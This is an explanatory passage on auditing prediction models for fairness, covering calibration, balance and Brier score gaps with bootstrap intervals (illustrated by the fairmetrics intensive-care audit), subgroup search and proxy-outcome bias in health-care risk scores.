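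Meike Zehlike and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, propose an algorithm that adjusts scores to a numerically weighted compromise between calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. They tested it on synthetic data, COMPAS and online retail data, and discuss how it might help organisations with conflicting duties under European rules such as the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. The method makes the compromise explicit, which is useful to a regulator, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and statutes rarely specify them. A compromise score also loses calibration's main practical advantage, because a judge who sees 0.6 can no longer read it as a 60% chance without knowing the defendant's group and the weights.

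## Measuring the gaps on real data

The worked examples so far treated every share and average as exact. A hospital or court has only a sample of people, often with few positives in the groups it worries about most, so it has to judge whether a gap in the sample comes from the model or from chance.

### An audit of intensive-care predictions

Benjamin Smith, Jianhui Gao, Benson Chou and Jessica Gronsbell wrote the R package fairmetrics because other fairness software gave estimates without measuring their uncertainty. Their paper, *Fairmetrics*, demonstrates the package on 1,776 patients with respiratory failure from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care records. A positive is a patient who died within 28 days of entering hospital. Smith and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the first 700 patients, then scored the other 1,076 and compared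 women with men.

| | Preprint, June 2025 (women, men) | Published, September 2025 (women, men) | Published gap and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Average score of positives | 0.47, 0.37 | 0.46, 0.37 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Average score of negatives | 0.16, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |
| False negative rate | 0.36, 0.59 | 0.38, 0.62 | −0.24 (−0.39 to −0.09) |
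| False positive rate | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Positive predictive value | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.66 | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) |

The preprint and published version of *Fairmetrics* agree on everything important. The preprint reports averages of 0.47 and 0.37 for positives but a gap of 0.09, a small inconsistency that the published version corrects.

Both balance conditions fail because women have higher average scores in both classes. If patients with high scores get closer attention, men's lower scores put those who are going to die at a disadvantage. The developers chose a threshold of 0.41 to keep the overall false positive rate near 5%. At that threshold, the model misses 62% of the men who died and 38% of the women who died. The interval for the gap in Brier scores contains zero, so the audit shows no clear violation of Brier score parity.

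The model is a demonstration, and a hospital could not use it. In an early fairmetrics tutorial, which reports the same results for these measures, the predictors include the length of the hospital stay, which is not known at admission.

### Why the Brier scores are close and the averages are not

The audit's table omits base rates, which matter for interpreting it. The tutorial gives death rates of 19% for women and 14% for men, apparently for all 1,776 patients. It also gives the overall false positive rate for the test set to seven digits. The only test-set counts that fit that figure and the published rates are 78 deaths among roughly 460 women (17%) and 88 among roughly 620 men (14%).

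Higher scores for women reduce the squared error for women who died and increase it for women who survived. These effects largely cancel in the Brier score. If every patient had the average score for their sex and outcome, women who died would add 0.050 to the women's Brier score and women who survived would add 0.019, for a total of 0.069. For men, the total would be 0.065, with 0.056 from those who died and 0.009 from survivors. The totals are almost the same even though the average scores of women and men differ by 9 points among patients who died and 5 among survivors.

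The base rates also allow a rough check of calibration. The women's average score is about 0.17 × 0.46 + 0.83 × 0.15 = 0.20, while 17% of them died. The men's average score is about 0.14, and 14% of them died. The model therefore seems to overestimate women's risk by about 3 points and to be right on average for men. The excess for women is only about twice its standard error, so this evidence is only suggestive.

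The difference in base rates alone would probably not produce balance gaps this large. If the scores were calibrated and equally informative for both sexes, with a skill score of about 0.35, a 3-point difference in base rates would produce a gap of about 2 points in each class. Both of the audit's intervals exclude a gap that small. The rest of each gap could come from the overstated risk for women or from scores that are more informative for one sex.

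A calibration curve for each sex would help to distinguish these explanations. To draw one, an analyst groups patients into bins by score and plots the share who died in each bin against the bin's average score. Unlike the averages for each sex, the curves would show whether the model overstates women's risk at every score or only among low-risk patients.

### An interval that contains zero

The early tutorial was wrong to conclude from the similar positive predictive values that the model satisfied sufficiency. The interval runs from −0.21 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with a flag being much less reliable for women than for men. Only 77 women and 50 men had scores above the threshold. The current tutorial, fairmetrics' *Assessing Model Fairness Across Binary Protected Attributes*, corrects the error and calls such a result inconclusive.

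The same applies to the Brier scores. Their ratio has an interval of 0.89 to 1.43, so the women's score could be 11% better than the men's or 43% worse. To support a claim of equality, an auditor should choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 0.02, the interval of −0.01 to 0.03 would fail this check. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many patients, or around 4,300 in the test set.

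The current tutorial also repeats the audit for patients aged 60 and over. Women now have the lower Brier score, 0.14 against 0.16 for men, but the interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.01, so its direction remains unclear. Women still have higher average scores in both classes, by 9 points among positives and 4 among negatives, and both intervals exclude zero. In this audit, the balance gaps are more consistent than the Brier gap.

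### How the bootstrap produces the intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by resampling the patients already in the data. For the gap in Brier scores, the package's source code, *R/eval_bs_parity.R*, follows these steps:

1. Calculate the Brier score for each sex in the test set and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw women at random from the test set, putting each one back after the draw, until there are as many as before. Some women will appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for men.
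3. Calculate the gap in Brier scores for this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 2,500 gaps.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 2,500 gaps as the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the original gap.

For ratios, the package applies the same steps to the logarithm of the ratio and then converts the limits back. The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. In the current tutorial, the number of false negatives per false positive is 1.03 for women and 2.78 for men. The interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 0.1, which includes zero, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.17 to 0.79, which excludes one.

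Petersen and colleagues take the middle 95% of the resampled values instead of their standard deviation. That method doesn't require the values to be spread symmetrically, so it may suit small groups better.

The published Brier gap is less precise than it looks because another source file, *R/ModelPerformance.R*, rounds each group's Brier score to two decimal places before the package subtracts one from the other. A reported gap of 0.01 could therefore be anything from just above 0 to just below 0.02. Users can avoid this by asking for more digits.

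The intervals also leave out variation from the random choices a random forest makes during training, because the bootstrap resamples the test patients but keeps the same trained model. The false negative rate for men was 0.59 in the preprint, 0.62 in the published paper and 0.57 in the current tutorial, while the average score of men who died was 0.37 in all three. Averages are less sensitive to small changes in the scores because they don't depend on a threshold, which is a practical advantage of balance over error rates.

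### Small groups and many groups

Balance for the positive class uses only people who had the outcome, so even a large group provides little evidence if few of its members had it. In the fairmetrics audit, the interval for positives extends 0.05 on either side of the gap, compared with 0.02 for negatives. If a hospital split both sexes into four age bands with equal numbers of deaths, each interval for positives would extend about 0.10 on either side, which is more than the 0.09 gap the audit found.

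Brier scores and class averages are at least correct on average in small samples. Chance inflates estimates of calibration error, however, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a group of N people has perfectly calibrated scores, and an analyst sorts them into K equal bins. In a bin of n people with score s, the observed share of positives has a variance of s(1 − s)/n. If s(1 − s) averages 0.16, the estimated miscalibration will average

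K × 0.16/N,

although the true value is zero. With ten bins, this is 0.0016 for a group of 1,000 and 0.016 for a group of 100. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 4 and 13 percentage points. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that the scores were three times worse calibrated for the smaller group, when they are perfect for both.

Petersen and colleagues reduce this bias by subtracting an estimate of the part due to chance, which is r(1 − r)/(n − 1) for a bin of n people with observed share r. They also use as many bins as possible while keeping at least ten people in each bin and a calibration curve that never falls. Their estimate was less biased than the standard ones in simulations with both well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores.

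Better estimates don't make up for a lack of data. Petersen and colleagues predicted reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia and used a fifth of them as the test set. Even after excluding groups with fewer than 100 people, they found it nearly impossible to make reliable statements about fairness. A second study, which predicted depression from a national registry, had about 160,000 people in its test set and at least 2,000 in each group. In this study, they could show that the model was better calibrated for some groups than for others.

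The Catalan study compared 41 groups. An auditor who tests each group against everyone else at the 5% level should expect about two to appear different even if the model works equally well for all of them. Dividing the 5% by 41 makes such false alarms less likely, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect.

The fairmetrics package compares only two groups at a time, and its developers say there is no consensus on how to handle more. In their tutorial, they suggest comparing each group with all the others combined. Petersen and colleagues prefer to report an interval for each group and leave the comparison to people who know the subject. Separate intervals work well for a long list of groups, but for a specific pair, the interval for the gap is more informative, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero.

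### Scores that are not probabilities

The Brier score and calibration within groups both require scores to be probabilities. A random forest's score is the share of its trees that predict the outcome, so a score of 0.46 means that 460 of 1,000 trees predicted death. The share of patients with that score who die may not be 46%. COMPAS scores are not on a scale from 0 to 1.

Analysts can use separate data to convert scores into probabilities, as Petersen and colleagues did before testing their models. An auditor should use the same conversion for both groups, because using a different one for each can hide errors. Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups score 7, and 60% of those in the first group and 50% of those in the second are rearrested. A single conversion gives them all a probability of 0.55, and the audit finds that this is 5 points too low for the first group and 5 points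 too high for the second. Separate conversions give them 0.60 and 0.50, and the audit finds no error, although the judge still sees a 7 in both cases. A developer who wants calibrated scores may still prefer separate conversions.

### Searching for badly served subgroups

An audit by sex can miss a problem that affects only older women with low blood pressure. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree" that searches for such subgroups, so the auditor doesn't have to name them.

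The method sorts patients by one characteristic, such as age, and compares the share of all actual deaths up to each age with the share of all predicted deaths. If patients under 60 account for 20% of actual deaths but 30% of predicted ones, the gap at age 60 is 10 percentage points. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the method keeps each patient's outcome and score paired and shuffles the pairs among the patients' ages 500 times.

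It repeats this test for every characteristic, splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, and then searches within each part. It stops when no gap is statistically significant after correcting for the number of characteristics, or when the tree is five levels deep.

If doctors respond to a high score with an effective treatment, fewer patients die and an accurate model appears to overstate their risk. This problem also affects the Brier score and balance. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without the treatment, which requires data on the main reasons some patients got it and others did not.

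In simulations with 1,000 patients and no miscalibration, the tree found a false subgroup 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It made at least one split in 94% of runs when the miscalibration was large. But it identified the responsible characteristics in only 6% of runs when the miscalibration was small, so a tree without splits is weak evidence that a model works equally well for everyone.

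Neher and Wolfson also tested six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from the GUSTO-I trial of the early 1990s. All six seemed well calibrated overall, but one understated the risk for a subgroup of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a prolonged time to relief, and overstated it for another subgroup of 5,993 American patients. Most subgroups involved three or more characteristics, and many of the patterns reappeared in patients the search had not used.

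The method compares shares of deaths, so doubling every score would not change the statistic. An auditor therefore has to check overall calibration separately. The method can also miss errors at high and low scores that cancel out within a subgroup. Neher and Wolfson describe the sizes of the gaps as exploratory, since searching for the largest gaps tends to exaggerate them.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

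Death can be recorded reliably, but many models predict a proxy for the outcome that matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial tool behind the care-management example. The tool predicted costs instead of need for care. They attributed the lower spending on Black patients to unequal access to care.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients the tool rated very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

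A made-up example shows why no measure based on the recorded outcome would reveal this. Suppose a positive in group A is now a patient with high costs, and every patient in group A who needs care gets it, so the patients with high costs are the ones who need care. Group N has the same scores and costs, but 15 of its 100 members need care and do not get it. Of these 15, 10 have a score of 0.2 and 5 have a score of 0.8.

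| | Group A, cost or need | Group N, cost | Group N, need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share positive among those scored 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share positive among those scored 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

An audit that used costs as the outcome would find perfect calibration, Brier score parity and balance for both classes, but all of them fail when the outcome is need. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had separate data on patients' health, and an auditor who suspects that the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the real one needs similar data.

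### What researchers use in medicine

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 and found 42 relevant studies, which described 63 fairness measures. Of the measures, 33 require a threshold, 48 compare a model's performance with recorded outcomes, and only 5 focus on calibration. Researchers designed only 19 specifically for health care.

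Matos and colleagues think researchers rely too heavily on thresholds, which they often choose without a clinical reason. The counts are indirect evidence of this, since they show which measures researchers have proposed or described, not how often hospitals use them. The review also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness measures, even though the groups they compare are often small and very different in size. The fairmetrics audit does report these intervals.

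The review rates each measure as recommended under certain conditions, usable with caution, or inadvisable. Brier score parity and both balance conditions fall in the middle category. Matos and colleagues object to the Brier score for the same reason as Petersen and colleagues, and consider parity in it inessential. They find balance hard to interpret and say that nobody has properly studied it for clinical models. They recommend comparing AUCs if a calibration measure is also reported, and want a calibration plot for every group.

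They also suggest that a measure that ignores outcomes, such as a comparison of average scores, might have exposed the cost-based tool's problem earlier. But such a measure can fail too. Groups A and N both have an average score of 0.5, although 50% of group A and 65% of group N need care.

Only one of the 63 measures, subgroup net benefit, assesses whether decisions based on the scores would help patients. Matos and colleagues recommend it when there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold. They describe a study of 477,558 people in the UK that compared models for referring patients to a diabetes prevention programme, using a threshold of 15%. Including ethnicity as a predictor increased the net benefit for Asian and Black patients.
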